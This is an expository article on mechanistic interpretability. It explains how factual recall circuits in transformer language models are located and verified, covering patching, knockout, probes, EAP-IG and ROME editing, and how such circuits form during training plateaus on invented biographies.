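# How Factual Recall Circuits Form During Training Plateaus

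## Facts, attention and flat stretches in training

In factual recall, a language model correctly completes a statement such as "The capital of Canada is" using only what training has left in its weights. The model learns these answers as training adjusts it to predict text, but not at an even pace. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers are common, then made no visible progress for a long stretch, and only afterwards learned which answer belongs to which person. During the flat stretch, the attention patterns that recall depends on were already forming.

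Research on how factual recall circuits form during training plateaus draws on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations, and on the study of learning dynamics, or how a network changes during training.

### Predicting tokens and correcting errors

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Most common English words are single tokens, while an unusual surname may take three or four. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare training to a game that goes back to Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. The model goes through billions of tokens this way. After each wrong guess, training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights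 (the numbers that determine what it computes), to make the correct token more probable next time.

The size of a miss is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Heintz (2026), in a set of lecture slides, derives it from the aim of choosing the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. That probability is a product of a great many numbers no larger than one, so one takes logarithms, adds them up, and flips the sign so that smaller is better:

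$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 on the correct token gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

Suppose 100 cities are equally common as birthplaces, and each is a single token. A model that has learned this distribution but nothing about any individual can do no better than give each city a probability of 1 percent. Its loss on birthplaces is then 4.6, however good its grammar. (If some cities are more common than others, the loss is the entropy of the distribution, which is lower.) Zucchet and colleagues call this value the no-knowledge baseline, and their models' loss got stuck there.

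Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Computing these numbers one at a time would be impractical for a model with billions of weights. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass, starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input. The error signal returns along the connections that carried information forward, and a connection that carried little forward tends to pass little back. This matters for factual recall because the error arises where the model predicts "Ottawa", while the token that should have determined the answer, "Canada", is elsewhere in the text.

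### One transformer block

The dominant architecture for language models is the transformer, a stack of similar blocks. Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding, and from then on each position in the text has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. A block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer (also MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add to the stream and neither overwrites it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research that leaves out a normalisation step for simplicity, block $\ell$ computes

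$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector that produces the prediction is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers added. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory. This additive form is a large part of why researchers can study one component at a time, by removing or replacing its contribution and seeing whether the answer changes.

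An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The softmax function turns the match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ into a weight:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

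where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at $t$ because a model that predicts from left to right has no access to later tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the stream at position $t$. Queries and keys thus determine where a head reads, and values determine what it brings back.

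With ten positions and equal scores, the formula gives each position a weight of 0.10. Raising one score by 3 increases that position's weight to 0.69, and raising it by 5 increases the weight to 0.94. Untrained models start with nearly equal weights. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The emergence of sparse attention* that if a single token determines the answer, that token at first contributes very little to the prediction. In a context of 512 tokens, it gets about 0.2 percent of the weight. The "sparse attention" in their title means that nearly all the weight is on a few tokens.

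The feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, with the same matrices at every position. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, and in the original transformer it sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $W_1$ responds to some pattern in the incoming vector $h$, and the layer adds the matching column of $W_2$ when that pattern is present. The layer therefore works roughly like a lookup table that takes the vector for a name and returns stored details about whoever or whatever has that name. But it has no access to other positions, so if "capital" and "Canada" are in different places, no feed-forward layer can combine them until attention has brought their information to the same position.

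### A fact, and two ways to recall it

A fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" has a subject (Canada), a relation (capital) and an attribute (Ottawa). *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), like much of the literature, uses "object" for the attribute. The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the attribute, which takes several components in sequence.

Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and its edges are the flows of information between them. In the recall circuit, attention gathers the tokens of the subject's name, feed-forward layers retrieve what the weights store about that subject, and attention then carries the requested attribute to the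 position that predicts the answer. Any such description is a hypothesis about a model and may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation validated at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training) may not hold at others, since the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same.

The recall circuit handles parametric recall, in which the answer comes from the weights. A model can also copy from its prompt. If the prompt contains "Mira Kovac lives in Lima", the model can complete a later "Mira Kovac lives in" even if her name never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute this kind of copying to pairs of attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. If A was followed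 by B earlier and the current token is A, the head in the later layer, called the induction head, uses that information to find B and raise its probability. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no stored fact could help.

Later work showed that in-context copying is more varied. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens and handle tasks such as word-by-word translation. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, are another group. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the top 2 percent of function-vector heads and induction heads in twelve models and finds no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15 percent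 overlap in the other five.

Copying and parametric recall can compete within one model. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added steering vectors to the internal activations of three models and could switch them between copying and recall in either direction. Copying was easy to trigger from many places in the input, but restoring recall was fragile and depended heavily on intervening at the tokens of the answer itself.

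Much of the evidence on how circuits form concerns copying from context rather than recalling facts stored in the weights. Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Most of that ability arrived in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as induction heads formed. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues suspect that copying and factual recall emerge from a common cause, since both need attention to settle on a few tokens. That seems plausible for the attention that factual recall needs. But factual recall also requires the weights to store every fact separately, and results about induction heads have little bearing on that, because an induction head works for any pair of tokens once it exists.

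### Knowing a fact and memorizing a sentence

A model that assigns high probability to "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is" may only have memorized that sentence. Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information that a model stores independently of the form in which it appeared in training. If a model remembers only the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and can't use the fact in other contexts, they call that memorization. They test for knowledge by withholding some sentence templates for each person during training, then measuring the loss on that person's attributes in the withheld templates.

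Varied wording matters for learning as well as testing. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that models recall a fact reliably only if they were trained on it in diverse forms, and that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer "B is A". The biographies always put the person before the attribute, so the loss on them measures whether a model can recall a birthplace from a name, not the reverse.

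### Flat loss, and how it differs from grokking

A plateau is a stretch of training in which performance on a task barely changes, between two periods of improvement. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) produced a clear example by training a one-layer transformer on a toy task. The model receives 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17, except that the first output is a copy of the first input. It learned to copy the first input quickly. The loss then stayed flat for a while before falling steeply.

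Every training step used a fresh batch of examples, so training loss and test loss were nearly equal, and both were flat. The model had learned the easy part of the task but was failing at the rest, on training and test examples alike. The plateau in factual recall looks the same, and there the easy part is how often each answer occurs overall.

Grokking also produces a flat line and is easy to confuse with the plateau in factual recall. In *Grokking* (2022), the paper that introduced the term, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a table of some arithmetic operation and tested them on the missing entries. In modular division, the models came close to perfect accuracy on the training entries early on, but took about 1,000 times as many steps to begin rising above chance on the missing ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking as near-perfect test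 accuracy that comes much later than near-perfect training accuracy. A model stuck at the no-knowledge baseline has not reached near-perfect training accuracy, since it cannot yet give the attributes of the people in its training data. Power and colleagues made a similar distinction between grokking and an earlier learning curve of similar shape, which they attributed to difficulty of optimization.

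Arithmetic and factual recall also need different kinds of tests. A missing entry in an arithmetic table can be worked out from the rule behind the other entries, but no rule gives Ottawa as Canada's capital from the capitals of other countries. A fair test of recall therefore has to use subjects that appeared in training, with new wording. Explanations of grokking in which a general rule replaces a memorized table need further argument before they can be applied to facts.

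The finding that a network's mechanism can develop while its score stays flat does seem to carry over. Barez and colleagues report that in grokked networks, the circuit that eventually generalizes grows gradually through the flat stretch, well before test accuracy changes. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of attention that fell on the positions relevant to each sum. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, and a noticeable part of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely decreasing. Researchers usually define such measures by looking at the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures can therefore show that something was forming, but so far they have rarely predicted it.

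A plateau can be partly an effect of the metric. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can stay flat while the probability of the right answer slowly rises. In another experiment with biographies, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports flat accuracy during a period when the models had finished learning from the words of the sentence templates and had only just begun to learn from the names. Zucchet and colleagues rely mainly on the loss, which registers small gains in probability, and their loss was also flat. That makes the metric a less likely explanation for their plateau, but it leaves open what changes inside a model during one.

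## Dissecting trained models: the recall circuit and the methods that find it

To follow a circuit as it forms, researchers first need to know what it looks like in a finished model. For factual recall, they worked this out mostly between 2022 and 2024 by analyzing open models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J). Work since 2025 has made the methods more reliable and applied them to newer models, and some of the results complicate the earlier account.

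### Restoring a lost fact: activation patching

Activation patching means running a model on two inputs, copying an internal activation from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version for facts called causal tracing, which uses three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the name unusable and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third run, they keep the same noisy embeddings but restore the clean activation at one position and layer. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that activation carried enough information to repair the prediction.

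Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The strong effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. Activations in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the answer.

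To test whether the feed-forward layers themselves perform the recall, the researchers froze these layers in their corrupted state and repeated the restoration. Clean activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they matter only because later feed-forward layers process them. Freezing attention caused no similar change. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

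Both the averages and the freezing test have since drawn criticism. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) notes that the traces of many individual facts lack the pattern that the averages show. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) objects that the freezing test does not suppress the influence of attention well enough, so it blocks each module's output directly. In models based on Qwen, a family of open models, early attention at the subject's last token contributed more to recall than the feed-forward layers. The paper takes this as evidence that attention helps to store facts. That doesn't quite follow, because early attention at this position also gathers the tokens of the subject's name, which the model needs in full to look up the fact.

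Random noise has a drawback of its own, since it pushes embeddings to values that no real text produces. Much later work takes the corrupted activations from a second real prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of Canada is" and the corrupted one is "The capital of France is". The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a token gets before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and a lead of $d$ makes one token $e^d$ times as probable as another. With invented numbers, let "Ottawa" lead "Paris" by 4.0 in the clean run and trail it by 3.0 in the corrupted run. Now copy the feed-forward outputs at "Canada" into the run on France, and suppose "Ottawa" leads by 1.2. The patch has recovered

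$$\frac{1.2-(-3.0)}{4.0-(-3.0)} = \frac{4.2}{7.0} = 60\%$$

of the difference. "Ottawa" is now 3.3 times as probable as "Paris", although the prompt mentions only France.

These percentages need not add up to 100 across components, because two components that carry the same information may each restore most of the answer alone. The choice of the second prompt also determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here call for a capital city, so a component that raises the logits of all capitals equally doesn't change the logit difference, and the test misses it no matter how much it helps the model answer with a city.

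The denominator is a serious obstacle to studying plateaus. A model at the no-knowledge baseline makes the same predictions for every person, so the clean and corrupted runs have the same logit difference, leaving nothing for patching to recover. Studies of recall usually select facts that the model already gets right. Zucchet and colleagues avoided the problem by patching attention patterns while a model trained.

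### Cutting the routes to the answer: attention knockout

Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show how it moves between positions. Only attention can move it, so Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, cut attention connections and measured how much recall suffered. They cut a connection by setting the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They blocked the last position of the prompt from reading either the subject's tokens or the remaining tokens, which express the relation. Each block covered a window of neighbouring layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J, and they used about 1,200 facts per model.

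Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were earlier. This order of layers was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. So the position that predicts the answer receives the relation first and information about the subject later.

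Geva and colleagues examined what the model had assembled at the subject's last token by that stage. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". As a rough measure of relevance, they calculated the share of the 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this position lowered the share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30 percent. This again points to feed-forward layers, but to earlier ones than Meng and colleagues had emphasized.

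The answer was rarely prominent in that representation. When attention brought it to the last position, it had ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens at the subject's position, so attention must select an attribute rather than copy whatever stands out. In 68.2 percent of the queries, the model's answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's update to the last position. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31.3 percent. The weights of a single head were enough to link one of the subject's tokens to the answer in 30 percent of these attention updates in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J. Some factual knowledge thus appears to be in the attention heads themselves, which does not fit the strict division in which feed-forward layers store facts and attention only moves them.

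Knockout can miss information about the subject that spread to other positions in earlier layers, because blocking the direct connection in later layers does not stop it. Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but does not rule it out. The projection onto the vocabulary is also only approximate, especially in early layers, so part of the rise in relevant tokens may reflect representations becoming easier to read. Geva and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely to explain the whole trend.

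### Reading activations: probes and logit attribution

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict an athlete's sport from the residual stream at the end of the athlete's name, the information is present there in a simple form. But the model doesn't necessarily use that information, because there may be no later component that reads it.

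The interpretability team at Google DeepMind narrowed this gap in *Fact Finding* (2023), while studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports. Besides training ordinary probes, the team built one directly from the model's weights. A head in layer 16 reads the final token of the athlete's name and raises the logit of the right sport. Multiplying the head's value and output matrices by the matrix that produces the logits gives a linear classifier without any training. The team replaced everything the model computes from layer 16 onwards with this classifier and still got 98 percent of the athletes right, compared with 100 percent for the full model on the same selected set. Such a probe is harder to overfit, and it corresponds to a computation the model actually performs.

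Direct logit attribution makes use of the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The map from the final residual stream to the logits is linear, apart from a normalization step that researchers treat as a scaling factor. The logit of an answer $a$ therefore splits into one term for each component:

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) \approx \sum_c u_a \cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, and $u_a$ is the output vector for token $a$. A large positive term means that the component directly promotes the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) extends the method by splitting each head's output by the positions it reads. The output is a sum over those positions, weighted by attention, so one can separate what a head contributes by reading the subject from what it contributes by reading the relation.

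Logit attribution measures only direct contributions to the answer, so on its own it cannot detect the lookup step of recall. The feed-forward layers that look up a subject write to the subject's position, but the model produces the answer at the last position. These layers affect the answer only through attention heads that later read their output, so their direct contribution is zero.

### Scoring every connection: edge attribution patching

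Patching is slow when one wants to test connections as well as components. GPT-2 small, a model with only 12 layers, has 32,491 connections between its heads and feed-forward layers, and each needs its own run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in loss is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

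where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. (The loss here is just the chosen metric, such as the logit difference, with its sign flipped.) The formula multiplies how much the activation changes by how sensitive the loss is to such a change. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole model.

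A linear estimate like this goes wrong where the loss curve is flat. Take an invented activation $z$ that contributes $\min(z, 1)$ to the metric, and let it be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting it lowers the metric by 1. But at $z = 3$ a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is zero too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. The result is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

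$$S(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts are $x$ and $x'$, and $m$ is the number of steps from one to the other, which Hanna and colleagues set to 5. In the toy example, if the blends put $z$ at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the gradient is 1 at the lowest value and 0 at the rest. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.2 by the distance of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to 1.

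The researchers then keep the connections with the largest scores and discard the rest. Hanna and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small on six tasks, including a factual one in which the model should complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". At every circuit size, EAP-IG circuits recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the full model's performance than circuits found with the plain gradient. But when the model had to work out which of two named people receives something, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 percent, while circuits based on actual patching quickly exceeded 80.

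The method is now commonly used, including in studies of training. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, used it to find recall circuits at successive checkpoints and required each circuit to reach over 70 percent of the full model's performance. In GPT-2 small they kept 8,000 connections, roughly a quarter of the total. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for 1 to 2 percent of the connections and at least 85 percent of the performance. So "circuit" can mean anything from a compact mechanism to a large part of the model, and claims about how circuits change depend on which is meant.

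Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuit-finding methods on their benchmark, *MIB*, and found that EAP-IG did best on average. Information flow routes, which need no corrupted prompt, did worse but usually beat randomly chosen circuits. This ranking may not carry over exactly to open-ended factual recall, because the benchmark's closest task is a set of multiple-choice science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved on earlier results by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the gradient estimate. Even with these improvements, the scores only suggest which components belong to the circuit, so researchers still have to test it.

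### The standard account

By 2023, the different methods had converged on a common description. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has four steps:

1. In name grouping, early attention layers carry information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Neither token identifies the athlete without the other.
2. Early and middle feed-forward layers at "Jordan" look up what the weights store about the combined name and add it to the residual stream there.
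3. Attention passes the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last position of the prompt.
4. In extraction, attention heads in higher layers read the subject's position from the last position and bring back "basketball".

In this word order, the model processes "Jordan" before it has access to "sport". The lookup therefore cannot retrieve only the attribute the prompt will request. It has to retrieve several at once, which is why the account needs a separate extraction step.

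The *Fact Finding* investigation is the most detailed test of this sequence. Google DeepMind selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave more than 50 percent probability to the right sport. The team traced name grouping to the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1). For two-token names, they could replace these layers with little more than the sum of one fixed vector for the first name and another for the surname, with a modest loss of accuracy. Lookup took place mainly in feed-forward layers 2 to 6, after which the weight-derived probe could identify the sport with about 90 percent accuracy. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards did little harm to lookup. The prompt's topic also made little difference, since the model looked up the athlete's sport even when given only the name.

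Without the surrounding prompt or later attention, accuracy was 85 percent if the lookup stopped at layer 6 and up to 94 percent with more layers, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three sports. This strongly supports grouping followed by lookup, though only in one model and for one relation with three possible answers. Extraction was more complicated than in the standard account. The head in layer 16 reads the name from the last position, as expected, but it also works at the name's own position, where several later heads read its output.

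### One lookup, or many weak contributions?

Chughtai and colleagues found that recall in Pythia 2.8B is less selective than the account so far suggests, in which the relation works as a query and extraction returns the matching attribute. They split each head's logit attribution by source token and sorted the heads by which tokens their contribution to the answer came from. Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, largely regardless of the question. One of them promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports or cities, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward layers at the last position also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

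None of these is reliable alone, but their contributions add up. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that for "Germany has capital city" the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Berlin", "Rhine" and "BMW", and the relation heads add 2 to "Berlin", "London" and "Rome". Neither set of heads singles out "Berlin", but together they give it 4 and every other candidate 2, which makes the correct answer about 7.4 times as probable as any one of the others.

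Earlier methods partly hid this because the effects of components that promote all cities cancel out when a patching experiment compares two cities, as in the Ottawa and Paris example. Chughtai and colleagues criticize narrow circuit analysis for this reason. Their dataset was small and handwritten, but they found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia.

The additive account also suggests that training may build the relation part first and the subject part later, which would help explain the plateau. A model with only relation heads and the feed-forward layers at the last position would behave much like one at the no-knowledge baseline. But Chughtai and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results cannot establish the order.

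More recent work keeps the main steps of the standard account but finds that recall is more distributed. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to classify five relations using activations from four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, taken just before the model produced the second entity in a sentence. The prompts were varied natural text rather than the fixed templates used in most earlier studies. Probes that kept each attention head's contribution separate reached 90 to 91 percent accuracy, while probes on the combined attention output reached 75 to 87 percent. When the probes could use only what the heads had read from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65 percent. Most of the information about the relation must therefore come from elsewhere in the prompt, which is consistent with the third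 step of the standard account. Popovič and Färber warn, however, that their analysis of heads and tokens explains the probe's decisions, not the model's.

Other recent work studies components smaller than heads and layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features out of a very large set. Many researchers had trained them for several years because they assumed individual neurons were too entangled to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In a multi-step factual task, they also found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps such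 as going from a city to its state. Mueller and colleagues had likewise found autoencoder features no better than neurons for locating the variables in a computation. These results help research on training because neurons are available at every checkpoint, whereas an autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint may not suit the next.

### What it takes to verify a circuit

Finding components that matter is easier than showing that they form the circuit. To show the latter, researchers should check that the proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that other components are not compensating for what they removed.

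To test whether a circuit can reproduce the behaviour, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with corrupted ones. If the full model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted prompts, and the circuit scores $s$, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{s - b'}{b - b'}$$

This is the recovery percentage from the patching example, applied to a whole circuit. A value near 1 means the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The circuit can still be incomplete if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

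Overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for this test. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits' overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the category circuit recovered 61 percent of the performance on capitals, while the capital circuit recovered only 20 percent on categories. Overlap between checkpoints can mislead in the same way, because a circuit that increasingly resembles the final one may still lack the few connections that make it work.

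Removal tests need a control, since removing almost any group of heads can do some damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares removing a candidate circuit with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, and with removing every head in those layers. In a model of 51 million parameters that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, removing four heads reduced accuracy from about 96 to about 20 percent. Removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. The task is copying from context rather than parametric recall, but the controls apply to both.

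Xu trained this model six times from different random starting points, and all six versions learned the task with different heads. A circuit found in one training run therefore doesn't show which heads will matter in another. The functions of the heads may carry over, but researchers have to search for the heads that perform them again in every model. They can do this across checkpoints by screening for characteristic attention patterns.

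Compensation is the hardest possibility to exclude. If a second head delivers the answer only when the first fails, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Researchers have found such backup heads in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must identify who receives something. Mueller and colleagues point out that even exact patching scores each connection independently, so it may mispredict what happens when several fail together. One remedy is to remove components in groups. Another is to disable further random components in both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still behave alike, though Hanna and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear which removals are sensible. If recall really is additive, the problem matters in practice, because a mechanism with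 many parallel contributions will often survive the loss of one.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their causal traces to design an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, in which a vector for the subject acts as a key and the output is the stored value. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME takes the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle", computes a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and adjusts the matrix so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. On one test set, 99.8 percent of the edits in GPT-2 XL took effect. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

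Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether an edit's success depends on where causal tracing locates the fact. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, each at several layers, and compared the results with the traces for the same facts. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

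ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success, 58.5 percent on average, so tracing had more room to help. It still added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was on an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing.

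They interpret this to mean that tracing and editing test different things. Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt. An edit at another layer can override that information, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. The result therefore removes one argument for the standard account without refuting it. It also suggests that where a finished model stores a fact is partly accidental. If many layers could hold the fact, its location may depend on how training went.

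A successful edit can also be shallow. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested ROME on more than the rewordings used in earlier evaluations. After an edit such as making Rome the capital of Canada, the model often failed to apply the new fact when the relation was reversed or a word was replaced with a synonym. The paper concludes that ROME changes associations between particular tokens, which falls short of knowledge as Zucchet and colleagues define it.

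Researchers have kept using localization to guide editing despite the negative result of 2023. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find the circuit behind a behaviour and guide its edits. The 2023 result concerned layers, mostly chosen by causal tracing, and leaves open whether whole circuits are a better guide.

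## Controlled training on invented biographies

Open models are trained on so much web text that researchers can rarely work out how often a given fact appeared, in what wording, and alongside what else. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. In *How does data shape learning?*, a talk about this work, Zucchet (2025) explains that real text mixes many sources and requires many abilities at once, so a change in performance could have many causes. In the biographies, almost the only thing that stays hard to predict is which person has which attributes.

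### The people and their biographies

The design comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people with unique full names and six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and the employer's city. A program inserted these details into sentence templates, about 50 for each attribute, to produce six-sentence biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly wanted to know whether a trained model can answer questions about the biographies in its training data. In a March 2025 paper, Zucchet and colleagues used the same basic design to track how models acquire this knowledge during training.

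In their version, each person again has a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, a company and a location. Each attribute has 25 templates, which yield sentences like "James Frida Zhu's life began on March 16, 2042" and "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." The six sentences of a biography come in random order. In each sentence, the name and the words that express the relation come before the attribute, so the model has all the context it needs before it predicts "Shanghai."

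For each person, 20 of the 25 templates for each attribute are available for training. With six attributes and sentences in any order, that allows $20^6 \times 6!$ different biographies, or about 46 billion. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, draws new templates and a new order each time a person appears. It uses 50 templates per attribute, so there is practically no chance that the same biography appears twice in training.

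The main model is a GPT-style transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters, about a third the size of GPT-2 small. A model this small takes little compute to train, so it can be trained many times with one setting changed each time.

### Why some templates are held out

The remaining five templates for each person are used for testing. These are chosen separately for each person, so training includes every template but never pairs a person's details with the templates held out for that person. Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to explain a failure on the test.

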